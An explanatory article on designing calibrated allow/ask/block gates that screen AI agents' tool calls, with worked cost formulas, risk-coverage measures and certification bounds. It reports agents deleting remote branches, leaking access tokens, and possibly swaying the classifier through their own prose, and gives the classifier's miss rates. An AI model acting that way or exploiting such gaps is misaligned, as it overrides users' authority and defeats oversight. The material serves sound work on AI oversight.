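# Calibrated selective classification for allow, ask or block decisions under distribution shift

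## The decision to allow, ask or block

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools to read files, run commands, send messages or move money. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so developers put a gate between the model and its tools. The gate checks each proposed action before it runs and either allows it, blocks it or asks a person to decide. A gate that decides only the cases it can decide reliably, and refers the rest to a person, performs *selective classification*. It bases its decisions on probabilities, which are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies. For example, about nine in ten of the actions given a 90% chance of being acceptable should be acceptable. Calibration can fail under *distribution shift*, when the actions in use differ from those the developers used to set up the gate.

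A similar gate is already in everyday use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that a classifier, rather than the user, would by default review the coding agent's actions in new sessions on several paid plans. An October 22 update announced the same default for most of the company's Claude apps.

For example, a user might tell a coding agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code) in a company's shared code repository and to check that the tests still pass. The agent first proposes to read a project file, then to delete eleven branches from the company's server, and then, after a failed login, to send an access token to a debugging service outside the company.

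The gate should allow the file read because it changes nothing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts file reads on a fixed list of operations that skip the classifier. The gate should ask before deleting the remote branches, because deletion is destructive and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. This case comes from Anthropic's internal incident log, where an agent with much the same instruction listed the remote branches, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command. The gate should block the release of the token, because the request doesn't come close to authorising it and asking would only give a hurried person the chance to approve a leak. The incident log also records a milder case, in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster inside the company.

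### What the gate receives and returns

A gate needs more than the proposed action to make its decision. The same code upload can be routine if it goes to a private repository, or a leak if it goes to a public one. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) gives its gate five inputs: what the system remembers about the user, the user's task, the kind of application, the trace of earlier actions and their outcomes, and the proposed action itself.

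*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether gates account for this dependence on context. Each of its fifty scenarios places the same operation in four contexts, two that authorise it and two that do not. For instance, a refund is authorised while a delegation is active and forbidden once someone has revoked it. A gate that always allows, or always blocks, gets half the contexts wrong. Two of the eight gates made no errors on the 160 test cases, so the contexts contained enough information to decide correctly. Qwen3Guard screens text against a fixed list of unsafe content, which a refund request does not contain whether or not it is authorised. It allowed all 80 authorised requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

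More input does not always improve a classifier's decisions. The only parts of the session that Anthropic's classifier receives are the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, it also reads the project's standing instructions and a list of trusted destinations. Anthropic later added facts about the repository, such as whether it is public. The developers removed the agent's own prose so that it could not sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and they removed the results of tool calls because hostile instructions tend to arrive through them. When they put both back, performance on their test of overeager actions fell. When they instead removed the user's messages along with the prose and results, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic acknowledges that the chosen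 design has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

An evaluator can return more than a verdict. The one in *AgentTrust* (2026) also returns a risk level, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an explanation. One of its four verdicts, "warn", still lets the action run, so it should be grouped with "allow" when counting errors.

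If the gate decides a case itself, there are four possible outcomes. It can let an acceptable action through (a right allow), stop a harmful one (a right block), let a harmful one through (a false allow) or stop an acceptable one (a false block). Jing and colleagues' results show why all four need to be counted. They ran the small language model Qwen3.5-9B as a gate in two versions with the same prompt. They requested a decision and supporting evidence in both versions, but in the second they also forced the output into a fixed format. If the program could not parse an answer, the action did not run.

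| Outcome | Free format | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| Right allow (of 80 lawful requests) | 10 | 71 |
| False block (of 80 lawful requests) | 70 | 9 |
| Right block (of 80 forbidden requests) | 80 | 80 |
| False allow (of 80 forbidden requests) | 0 | 0 |

The two versions look equal if harm prevented is the only measure. Jing and colleagues traced 58 of the 80 correct blocks in the free format to unreadable answers and only 22 to a correct judgement, so the total overstates how well the gate judges.

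Engineers often report a gate's errors as a false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and a false-positive rate, the share of benign actions it blocks. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages, a fast filter and then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the review reduced the share of benign actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. Which result is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The 17% is a rough number because it is based on 52 real incidents, of which the classifier missed about nine.

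### What a safe/unsafe label loses

Many gates sort actions into only two classes, safe and unsafe. If the branch deletion is labelled safe, it runs, and the user may lose work. If it is labelled unsafe, the system around the gate has to treat it the same way as the token leak. Blocking both stops a clean-up that the user may well have wanted, while asking about both means the user could carelessly approve the leak.

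Chen and colleagues argue that the two-way label mixes up whether an action is harmful in itself and whether it suits this user's situation. Their own labelling guide has fourteen patterns. Four lead to "execute", including a pure read and a small, bounded write. Five lead to "ask", such as a payment with no amount, a file name that matches two files, or an approval the agent received only second-hand. The other five, which include data theft, credential theft and tampering with audit records, lead to "refuse" whatever the user intends. The label can also depend on the user's stored preferences. A routine write that would normally run becomes an "ask" if those preferences require confirmation before such changes.

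Phone agents need a similar division. *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels its safety tasks as safe to complete, to be confirmed first, or never to be done automatically. It then checks the record of what happened on the phone, because an agent can ask for confirmation to send a message it has already sent.

Anthropic's classifier can only allow or block an action, but the rules around it let the system ask the user in some cases. The Anthropic configuration guide distinguishes blocks that the user's intent can lift from blocks that it cannot. A force-push, which overwrites the shared history, is authorised if the user asks to force-push that particular branch, but not if the user only asks to "clean up the repo". Sending data outside the organisation stays blocked even if the user asks for it. Users can also write explicit rules, and the software applies deny rules first,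 then ask rules, then allow rules. Anthropic explains that an ask rule therefore produces a prompt even when a more specific allow rule matches the same command. The system also prompts the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### Two meanings of "ask"

A gate may ask because it lacks the information to determine which label is right. Suppose the agent proposes to run a script whose contents the gate has not received. The script is either harmless or harmful, and anyone could find out which by reading it. The gate's stated probability that the action is acceptable, *p* from here on, is somewhere in the middle, so the gate abstains and asks. Better information makes this kind of asking rarer.

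The other kind remains even when the gate knows every fact about the repository: who wrote each branch, when anyone last used it, whether its changes have gone into the main version, and whether a backup exists. The user has said only "clean up old branches", and only the user can settle whether that includes the server copies, so "ask" is the correct answer. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) also treats asking as correct for truly ambiguous tasks, because the instruction and the state of the system together do not identify a single target. *LHAW* (2026) distinguishes a request with several valid readings from one that lacks a critical piece of information. A perfectly informed gate may have to ask about either.

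Asking is sometimes right even when nothing is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues' guide requires a final confirmation for a single large payment or a public announcement, even if the user has the authority on paper, so that a person takes responsibility for an irreversible step.

The difference matters when building or scoring a gate. The first meaning uses two labels, acceptable and harmful, and a question is a case left undecided. The second uses three labels, so a question can itself be right or wrong. A single *p* handles the vague request fairly well. If half the people who write "clean up old branches" want the server copies deleted, a calibrated gate outputs 0.5 and asks. It fails on the large payment, where *p* may correctly be 0.99 and a gate that uses only *p* will let the payment through. Such cases need a separate rule or a third label.

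A person is not always the right source to consult, either. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,022 steps in a customer-service benchmark at which information was at issue. The information was in a database or policy document in 89.1% of these steps and with the user in 10.9%. When a passenger asks for a "later" flight, for example, only the passenger can explain what "later" means, but the ticket number is in the booking system. The proportions would surely differ for a coding agent.

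Their method separates the two cases with entropy, a measure of how widely a probability distribution spreads. It is 0 bits if one action is certain and 1 bit if two actions are equally likely. The system draws up several interpretations of what the user wants and estimates, for each, how probable every next action is. Then

total uncertainty = disagreement between interpretations + average uncertainty within an interpretation.

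Suppose "later" has two interpretations, one pointing with certainty to the three o'clock flight and the other with certainty to the six o'clock flight. Averaging them gives each flight a probability of one half, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each interpretation has zero uncertainty on its own, so the whole bit comes from disagreement between them, and the system should ask the user. Now suppose both interpretations give each flight a probability of one half because nobody has checked which one has seats. The total is still 1 bit, but the disagreement is 0, and the system should query the booking system. A gate that measured only the total could not distinguish these cases. Li and colleagues compare the disagreement with its threshold first, since what to look up may depend on what the user meant. Some gates make the look-up one of their possible outputs. For example, *When Retrieval Metrics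 Mislead* (2026) uses "verify, then proceed" where others use "ask".

The gate may not be able to rely on the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that the language models they tested often recognised an ambiguous question when told to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered directly in ordinary question answering. The study covered questions rather than actions, but a gate has to catch the same kind of case, where an agent could recognise the ambiguity but doesn't ask about it.

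Designers also disagree about what belongs under "ask". The gate in *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) returns "ask" when the evidence for an action is incomplete and the action is reversible. But Chen and colleagues list irreversibility as a reason to ask. The same gate can therefore score well under one definition of "ask" and badly under the other.

### Scores, thresholds and data

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a few classes. The correct class of a case is its label. Most classifiers first compute a score, a number that expresses how strongly the case seems to belong to a class, and then compare it with a threshold. *ToolGate* (2026) is a simple example. A small statistical model turns a description of the proposed tool call into a score between 0 and 1, and the call runs if the score is at least 0.5. The label is whether the call helps the agent reach a correct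 answer. It doesn't measure harm, so a high score is not a reason to allow a payment.

With three answers and a single *p*, a gate needs two thresholds. If they are set at 0.05 and 0.95, for example, the gate allows a file read with *p* = 0.99, asks a person about a branch deletion with *p* = 0.5, and blocks the leaked token with *p* = 0.01. If the gate is a language model, its score can come from the probability it assigns to its answer token (the piece of text that carries the verdict), from the agreement among repeated answers, or from a number it writes in its output. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) describes measuring agreement by grouping the repeated answers by meaning.

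Labels depend on judgement, and careful people can disagree about them. Jing and colleagues' three security experts agreed on 186 of 200 contexts and discussed the other 14. Chen and colleagues had two language models label every step, then resolved the models' disagreements themselves.

Builders divide the labelled cases into three sets. They train the classifier on the training set, correct its probabilities and choose the thresholds on the calibration set, and use the test set only to measure the finished gate. Li and colleagues, like many others, call the set on which they tune their thresholds the "development set". The sets must not overlap, because a threshold chosen for doing well on certain cases will look better on those cases than on new ones. The effect is stronger for a classifier scored on its own training data.

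All three sets normally come from one distribution, meaning the kinds of cases that occur and how often each occurs. Suppose a gate lets through 10% of harmful actions and blocks 1% of acceptable ones. In a deployment where 10 actions per thousand are harmful, it blocks 9 of them along with about 10 acceptable actions, so roughly half its blocks are mistakes. With the same error rates in a deployment where 100 actions per thousand are harmful, it blocks 90 of them and 9 acceptable ones, so only one block in eleven is a mistake. The kinds of action can also change, so Chen and colleagues kept one of their nine services, an email server, out of the training data and used it only for testing.

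## How the costs of errors set the two thresholds

The thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95 in the last example were arbitrary. A designer can instead derive both from the costs of letting a harmful action through, stopping an acceptable one, and asking a person. The gate then takes the option with the lowest expected cost, meaning the average cost over many actions with the same *p*.

### Chow's reject option

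The idea comes from character recognition, which Chow (1957) treated as a statistical decision with weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. In the simplest version, an error costs 1, a rejection costs *c* and a correct reading costs nothing. If the most likely class has a probability of 0.7, choosing it costs 0.3 on average, so under Chow's rule the machine should reject the character if *c* is below 0.3.

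*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes with a rejection cost of *c* = 0.2. The classifier chooses the positive class if that class's probability is above 0.8, chooses the negative class if the same probability is below 0.2, and otherwise rejects the case. The more likely of two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a classifier would have no reason to reject anything if *c* were above 0.5.

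This version gives every error the same penalty. A gate needs one penalty for wrongly allowing an action and another for wrongly blocking one, because a leaked access token usually does far more damage than a blocked file read.

### The rule with unequal costs

Suppose a false allow costs 50, a false block costs 5, a question costs 1 and a right decision costs 0. The unit is one question, so the operator would put up with fifty questions to avoid one false allow. The expected costs for an action with probability *p* of being acceptable are

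- allow: 50(1 − *p*)
- block: 5*p*
- ask: 1

For the coding agent's three proposals, with the probabilities used earlier, they come to:

| Proposed action | *p* | Allow | Block | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | 0.99 | 0.50 | 4.95 | 1 | Allow |
| Delete the remote branches | 0.50 | 25.00 | 2.50 | 1 | Ask |
| Send the token outside | 0.01 | 49.50 | 0.05 | 1 | Block |

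Allowing and asking cost the same when 50(1 − *p*) = 1, which gives *p* = 0.98. Blocking and asking cost the same when 5*p* = 1, which gives *p* = 0.20. The gate therefore allows actions with *p* of at least 0.98, blocks those with *p* of at most 0.20, and asks about the rest. At *p* = 0.90, one in ten actions is harmful, so allowing them costs 5 each on average, compared with 1 for asking.

Yiyu Yao's theory of three-way decisions covers the general case, in which all six combinations of action and label can have their own cost. Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, derive the two thresholds from these costs. Write *A*, *Q* and *B* for the costs of allowing, asking and blocking, with a small *h* if the action is harmful and a small *a* if it is acceptable. Then

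allow threshold = (*A*ₕ − *Q*ₕ) / [(*A*ₕ − *Q*ₕ) + (*Q*ₐ − *A*ₐ)]

block threshold = (*Q*ₕ − *B*ₕ) / [(*Q*ₕ − *B*ₕ) + (*B*ₐ − *Q*ₐ)]

In the first formula, *A*ₕ − *Q*ₕ is the cost avoided by asking about a harmful action instead of allowing it, here 50 − 1 = 49. *Q*ₐ − *A*ₐ is the cost added by asking about an acceptable action instead of allowing it, here 1 − 0 = 1. The threshold is 49/(49 + 1) = 0.98. The second formula compares asking with blocking in the same way and gives 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. Both formulas assume that, for each label, asking costs at least as much as the right decision and less than the wrong one.

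The general formula is useful when asking a question costs more for one label than for the other. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a gate for instructions to robots, assigns a cost of 1 to asking about a clear instruction and 2 to asking about an unsafe one, because the robot may carry out the unsafe instruction if the person insists. Using those two costs in the example leaves the allow threshold at about 0.98 but raises the block threshold from 0.20 to 0.33.

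Liu and colleagues apply the formulas to oil exploration, where the middle option is to investigate further. For one type of oilfield, the company should investigate if the chance of oil is between about 17% and 40%. For another, the range is only 62% to 65%. If both have a 35% chance of oil, the company should investigate the first and leave the second alone.

The middle region can also disappear. If a question has cost *q*, the example's gate allows from 1 − *q*/50 and blocks up to *q*/5. As *q* rises, the thresholds move towards each other, and they meet at about 0.91 when *q* = 250/55, or about 4.55. If *q* is higher than that, the gate should never ask, and should instead allow above 0.91 and block below it.

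### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The formula 50(1 − *p*) gives the true average cost of allowing actions with a given *p* only if a share 1 − *p* of them are harmful. Suppose the gate outputs 0.98 for a hundred actions, but 7 of them are harmful. Allowing all of them costs 7 × 50 = 350, or 3.5 each, while asking about all of them would have cost 1 each. The gate calculates the cost of allowing as 1 each, so its output does not show the loss.

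*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of a threshold the probability is on, so some errors in *p* don't change the decision. If the gate outputs 0.5 for actions that are acceptable 70% of the time, it asks, which is also the right decision at 0.7. The probabilities have to be accurate near the thresholds, 0.20 and 0.98, and an average over all outputs, such as the expected calibration error, can hide inaccuracy near either one.

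Underestimates and overestimates near the allow threshold also have unequal consequences. A gate that outputs 0.93 when the true rate is 0.99 asks needlessly and loses 0.5 per action. Asking needlessly loses at most 1, the loss from the question itself, while allowing an action when the gate should have asked can lose up to 49, the difference between the losses from a false allow and a question.

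Two older papers address the problem by moving the thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites the same line of work for the finding that the rule performs poorly when the errors in the estimated probabilities are large.

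A gate can also work with uncalibrated outputs. If actions with an output of 0.995 turn out to be acceptable 98% of the time, and that rate rises with the output, the designer can raise the allow threshold to 0.995. But that threshold is right for one set of costs, and the designer has to search for a new one whenever a cost changes. If the probabilities are calibrated, the designer can calculate the new threshold from the formula. Derner keeps the probability estimates separate from the costs so that new costs require no refitting.

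### If the costs are hard to state

Liu and colleagues say that estimating losses is a main difficulty in applying the method. One reason, given by Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, is that errors and rejections may be measured in different units. An action that the gate wrongly allows might destroy a week's work or leak customers' records, while a question takes half a minute of someone's attention.

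A designer who picks thresholds by hand implicitly decides how bad each error is compared with asking a question. Thresholds of 0.95 and 0.05 are optimal if a false allow and a false block are each twenty times as bad as asking a question. Few operators would agree that blocking a legitimate clean-up is as bad as leaking a token.

Multiplying every cost by the same number leaves the thresholds unchanged. When correct decisions cost nothing, the operator therefore has to set only the costs of a false allow and a false block relative to the cost of asking a question. The next table shows how the thresholds change when one of these three costs changes and the other two stay fixed.

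| Change to the 50/5/1 example | Allow from | Block up to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| False allow costs 25 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| False allow costs 100 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| False block costs 2.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| False block costs 10 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Question costs 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Question costs 2 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

The cost of a false allow affects only the allow threshold, the cost of a false block affects only the block threshold, and the cost of asking a question affects both. Even a small increase in the allow threshold, from 0.96 to 0.99, cuts the tolerated share of harmful actions from 4% to 1%.

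A moderate error in the assumed costs does limited damage. If the designer assumes that a false allow costs 50 and the true cost is 100, the gate allows actions it should ask about only when *p* is between 0.98 and 0.99, and each one adds at most 1 to the expected cost. A tenfold error is worse: if the true cost is 500, the gate should ask up to *p* = 0.998, and allowing an action at 0.98 has an expected cost of 10, compared with 1 for asking.

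Derner calls his costs a stated preference, and he recalculated CATWAY's decisions under ten other sets of costs. The average cost per instruction in two new robot settings stayed between 0.050 and 0.091 as the cost of executing an unsafe instruction rose from 5 to 100, on a scale where a needless question costs 1. He did not ask the operators of a real robot for their costs, so the test shows how changing the costs affects the results, but not whether the original costs were sensible.

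Error costs can affect results much more when the systems being compared abstain at different rates. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) rescored the published results of eight older language models on short factual questions. OpenAI's o1-preview came first when a wrong answer lost as much as a right one gained, but fifth when a wrong answer lost twice as much. The same change moved Claude 3 Sonnet, which left 75% of the questions unanswered, from fourth to first. Ravikumar recommends publishing scores over a range of costs so that readers can look up the scores for their own costs. Publishing gates' scores this way would also help people compare them.

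Using a single set of costs for every action is a simplification. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that depends on the input, and a gate's error costs can vary in the same way. If running the wrong command in a scratch folder costs 4, the gate can allow it when *p* is at least 0.75. If leaking a production token costs 5,000, *p* must be at least 0.9998. Hardly any data set is large enough to check such a probability, so in practice the gate needs a fixed rule for this case.

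### What an answer is worth

A fixed cost of 1 for asking accounts for the interruption but not for the information in the reply. In decision theory, the *value of information* is the expected cost of the best decision made now minus the expected cost of the best decision made after the answer. The gate should ask when this value exceeds the cost of asking. Derner proves a version of this condition for a gate that asks once and then decides, and traces the criterion to work by Ronald Howard in 1966.

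If the person always answers correctly, the cost after asking is zero, so the value of information is the smaller of 50(1 − *p*) and 5*p*. This value exceeds 1 when *p* is between 0.20 and 0.98, so the fixed cost of 1 for asking gives exactly the right thresholds in this case. The value peaks at 4.55 when *p* is 0.91, so a question that costs more than that is never worth asking.

The thresholds change if the user's answer is less informative. Suppose an agent wants to run a script, *p* is 0.90, and the best decision without asking is to block, at an expected cost of 4.5. A user who wrote the script might say "yes, that's mine" with probability 0.8, which raises *p* to 1, and otherwise hesitate, which lowers it to 0.5. The expected cost is then 0 after a yes and 2.5 after hesitation, or 0.5 on average, so asking is worth 4.5 − 0.5 = 4. A user who has never seen the script can only guess,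 which moves *p* to 0.92 or 0.88 with equal probability. The best decisions then have expected costs of 4.0 and 4.4, an average of 4.2, so asking is worth only 0.3. The gate should block without asking this user, although *p* starts at 0.90 in both cases.

One answer from the user can also settle several actions. Suppose the gate assigns a 99% probability to the user wanting all eleven remote branches deleted and 1% to the user wanting none of them deleted. Each deletion has an expected cost of 0.5, which is less than the cost of 1 for asking, so a gate that evaluates each action separately allows all eleven. But together they have an expected cost of 5.5, and one question would settle them all.

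The value of an answer is harder to estimate than to define. Derner tested a version of CATWAY that replaced the fixed cost with an estimate of the cost remaining after the reply. On household instructions, this version had a cost of 0.637 per instruction, compared with 0.615 for the fixed-cost version, counting both the question and the decision after it. In the new robot settings, the two were nearly equal, at 0.348 and 0.352 respectively. The replies were scripted, so results with real users could differ.

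### If the number of questions is limited

Some operators know how many questions their staff can answer in a day but not what each one costs. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, describe this fixed-budget setting as relatively underexplored. It leads to the same kind of rule, in which the gate ranks actions by the expected loss from deciding each one without asking, then asks about those with the highest loss until the budget runs out.

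Suppose an agent proposes a thousand actions a day, with the same error costs as before:

| Actions | *p* | Best decision without asking | Expected cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.995 | Allow | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.97 | Allow | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.90 | Block | 4.50 |
| 20 | 0.50 | Block | 2.50 |
| 20 | 0.02 | Block | 0.10 |

At a price of 1, the gate would ask about the 80 actions in the three middle rows. If the staff can answer only 40 questions, the gate should ask about the actions at 0.90 and 0.50 and allow those at 0.97. Raising the price to 2 has the same effect as this limit, because it sets the thresholds at 0.96 and 0.40.

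Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy compares each case's expected cost with a single threshold, whether the designer sets a cost for rejection, a limit on how many cases to reject, or a limit on the average cost of errors among the decided cases. For a gate, this threshold on cost corresponds to two thresholds on *p*. A designer who sets a limit on questions doesn't have to assign them a cost but, as *MOBA* (2019) notes of such models, still has to know the costs of the errors.

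The equivalent price also shows how much additional staff would be worth. In the example, the first twenty questions save 4.5 each, the next twenty save 2.5 each and the next forty save 1.5 each. Chow described the same diminishing return in 1970. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold, so each further rejection removes less error than the one before.

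The equivalent price holds only for one mix of actions. If the number of actions at 0.90 rose from 20 to 60 and the staff could still answer only 40 questions, the price would rise from 2 to 4.5. The gate would then choose 40 of the 60 at random to ask about, and block the other 20 along with everything at 0.50.

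## Abstention: coverage, errors among decided cases, and certified thresholds

An operator who can't quantify how bad each error is can instead limit how often errors happen, for example by requiring that at most 1% of the actions a gate allows are harmful. The operator then needs a measure of errors among the cases the gate decides, and a way to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate within the limit on new cases.

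### Coverage and selective risk

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted the term "selective classification" for classification with a reject option. They called its central problem the risk–coverage trade-off, because a classifier can usually lower its error rate by deciding fewer cases.

A selective classifier has two parts. A predictor picks a class for every input *x*, and a selection rule *g* equals 1 if the classifier decides the case and 0 if it abstains. The rule usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, write the two measures as

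coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[error(*x*) · *g*(*x*)] / coverage

where E is the average over the distribution of cases and error(*x*) is 1 if the predictor is wrong and 0 if it is right. Coverage is thus the share of cases the classifier decides, and selective risk is the share of those that it gets wrong.

Suppose a classifier ranks 100 cases by confidence. It makes 1 error in the top 50, 3 in the next 30 and 6 in the last 20.

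| Cases decided | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 2% |
| Top 80 | 0.8 | 4 | 5% |
| All 100 | 1.0 | 10 | 10% |

This count of errors is too coarse for a gate because it treats false allows and false blocks alike. With the earlier costs of 50 for a false allow and 5 for a false block, the four errors at a coverage of 0.8 would cost 200 in total if they were all false allows and 20 if they were all false blocks. Franc and colleagues account for this difference by defining selective risk as the average cost of errors per decided case. A gate's developers can also report the share of allowed actions that are harmful and the share of blocked actions that are acceptable.

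### The risk–coverage curve and AUROC

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold loosens. In the example, selective risk rises from 2% at a coverage of 0.5 to 10% at full coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) averages selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. The example's AURC is about 0.037 if the errors are spread evenly within each of the three groups. Ranking the cases at random would give 0.10, and ranking all ten errors last would give 0.005.

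The area depends on both how many errors the classifier makes and how well it ranks them. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher score than a randomly chosen error, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 90 × 10 = 900 pairs of a correct case and an error. The correct case has the higher score in about 710 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.79.

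*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured both on real agents by running 16 systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated its confidence as a percentage. Answers with confidence above a threshold were accepted, and the rest were sent to a clinician.

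Across the 16 systems, AURC tended to fall as accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.80), while AUROC was almost unrelated to accuracy (−0.12). Qwen-3.7-Plus had one of the lowest accuracies, 66.4%, and the highest AUROC, 0.711. A buyer therefore can't tell much from an agent's accuracy about whether its confidence will tend to be lower when it is wrong.

Better ranking left less work for people. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had similar accuracies, 72.8% and 72.5%, but their AUROCs were 0.601 and 0.681. For the agent and its reviewers together to be reliably right in 76% of cases, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. These figures depend on reviewers getting 90% of their cases right, which the experiment did not test.

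Coarse scores also limit the choice of threshold, because a threshold cannot separate cases with the same score. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five different confidences, and no threshold met the requirement except one that sent every answer to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen ranked its answers better. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's answers needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold was much stricter than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

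### Choosing a score

The simplest confidence score is the *top probability*, the probability the classifier assigns to its chosen class. The *margin* is the gap between the two largest probabilities, or between the two largest logits, the raw outputs from which the probabilities are computed. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so lower entropy means higher confidence.

Top probability, entropy and margin can rank cases differently when there are three or more classes. Suppose a gate assigns allow, ask and block probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for an email, and 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 for a file edit. The email is more certain by top probability and by entropy (1.07 bits against 1.52), but the file edit is more certain by margin (0.22 against 0.01). With only two classes, all three scores give the same order, because each depends only on how far either class's probability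 is from one half.

*Energy* is the negative logarithm of the sum of *e* raised to each logit. It uses information that is lost when logits are converted to probabilities. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 10 and 8, about 0.88 and 0.12, but the energies are −2.1 and −10.1 respectively. A classifier that scores cases by energy accepts those with the lowest values.

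Developers can also train a separate model on past cases to predict the classifier's errors. It needs enough errors to learn from, and a good classifier makes few.

Heng and Soh ask what the best possible score would be. They treat abstention as a choice between two hypotheses, that the classifier is right about this input and that it is wrong. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, then gives the answer:

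best score = *p*ᶜ(*x*) / *p*ʷ(*x*)

*p*ᶜ(*x*) is how common the input *x* is among cases the classifier gets right, and *p*ʷ(*x*) is how common it is among cases it gets wrong. Deciding the cases with the highest ratio *p*ᶜ(*x*)/*p*ʷ(*x*) first gives the lowest selective risk at every level of coverage.

For example, suppose a gate decides 90 actions correctly and 10 incorrectly. File reads make up 27 of the correct decisions and 1 of the incorrect ones, so the ratio of their shares is 30% / 10% = 3. Deletions make up 9 of the correct decisions and 3 of the incorrect ones, so their ratio is 10% / 30%, or one third. The gate should therefore abstain on deletions before file reads. Their error rates, 3 in 12 for deletions and 1 in 28 for file reads, lead to the same order.

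Nobody can observe the ratio directly, so every practical score approximates it. Heng and Soh prove that the top probability is optimal if it equals the classifier's true chance of being right. The margin between the two largest logits is also optimal if that condition holds and almost all the probability lies on two classes. They also propose scores that don't rely on the classifier's probabilities, but compare an input's distance to training cases the classifier got right with its distance to those it got wrong.

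The likelihood ratio treats all errors as equally bad, so a gate with unequal error costs should still rank cases by expected cost.

### Good ranking without calibration

Only the order of the scores affects which cases a classifier decides. If all the scores are positive, a developer can square them and the threshold without changing which cases are decided. Any other strictly increasing transformation has the same result, so it leaves the risk–coverage curve, its area and the AUROC unchanged.

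In a two-class problem, *temperature scaling*, a common correction that divides all the logits by the same number, changes the top probabilities but keeps their order. With three classes the order can change. Halving the temperature in the example above moves the email's top probability from 0.50 to 0.51 and the file edit's from 0.48 to 0.63, so the edit now ranks above the email. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the logit margins, which Heng and Soh give as one reason to prefer the margin when the probabilities are badly calibrated.

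Squaring *p* keeps the actions in the same order but turns 0.6 into 0.36. If a gate has two thresholds on *p*, both must also be squared to keep its decisions the same.

Calibration therefore doesn't determine how well a score ranks actions. Suppose a gate outputs 0.60 for 500 actions, of which 99% are acceptable, and 0.40 for another 500, of which 1% are acceptable. Both scores are far from the true frequencies, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies 99% of the actions correctly. If a gate instead outputs 0.90 for every action and 90% of them are acceptable, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its risk-coverage curve is flat.

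A developer who tests each threshold on labelled cases needs only a good ranking and enough cases to test it on.

### How many cases certify a threshold

In the example of 100 cases, the top 50 contained one error, a selective risk of 2%. Another sample of 50 might contain three errors. A certified threshold comes with an upper limit on the true error rate that accounts for this chance variation.

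The *Clopper–Pearson bound* gives such a limit. If the classifier made *k* errors in *n* decided cases, the upper bound at 95% confidence is the error rate *r* at which *k* or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *r*ⁱ (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*. The bound is 9.1% for one error in 50 cases, 11.1% for 4 in 80, and 16.4% for 10 in 100. An observed error rate of 2% on 50 cases therefore supports a claim that the true rate is below 10%, but not that it is much lower.

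If there are no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05. For *r* = 1%, *n* must be at least log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1. A developer therefore needs 299 allowed cases, none of them harmful, to certify at 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of allowed actions are harmful. Cases that the gate blocked or asked about don't count towards the 299. One harmful case raises the requirement to 473, and two raise it to 628. Certifying a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 allowed cases, none of them harmful.

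### How to search for the threshold

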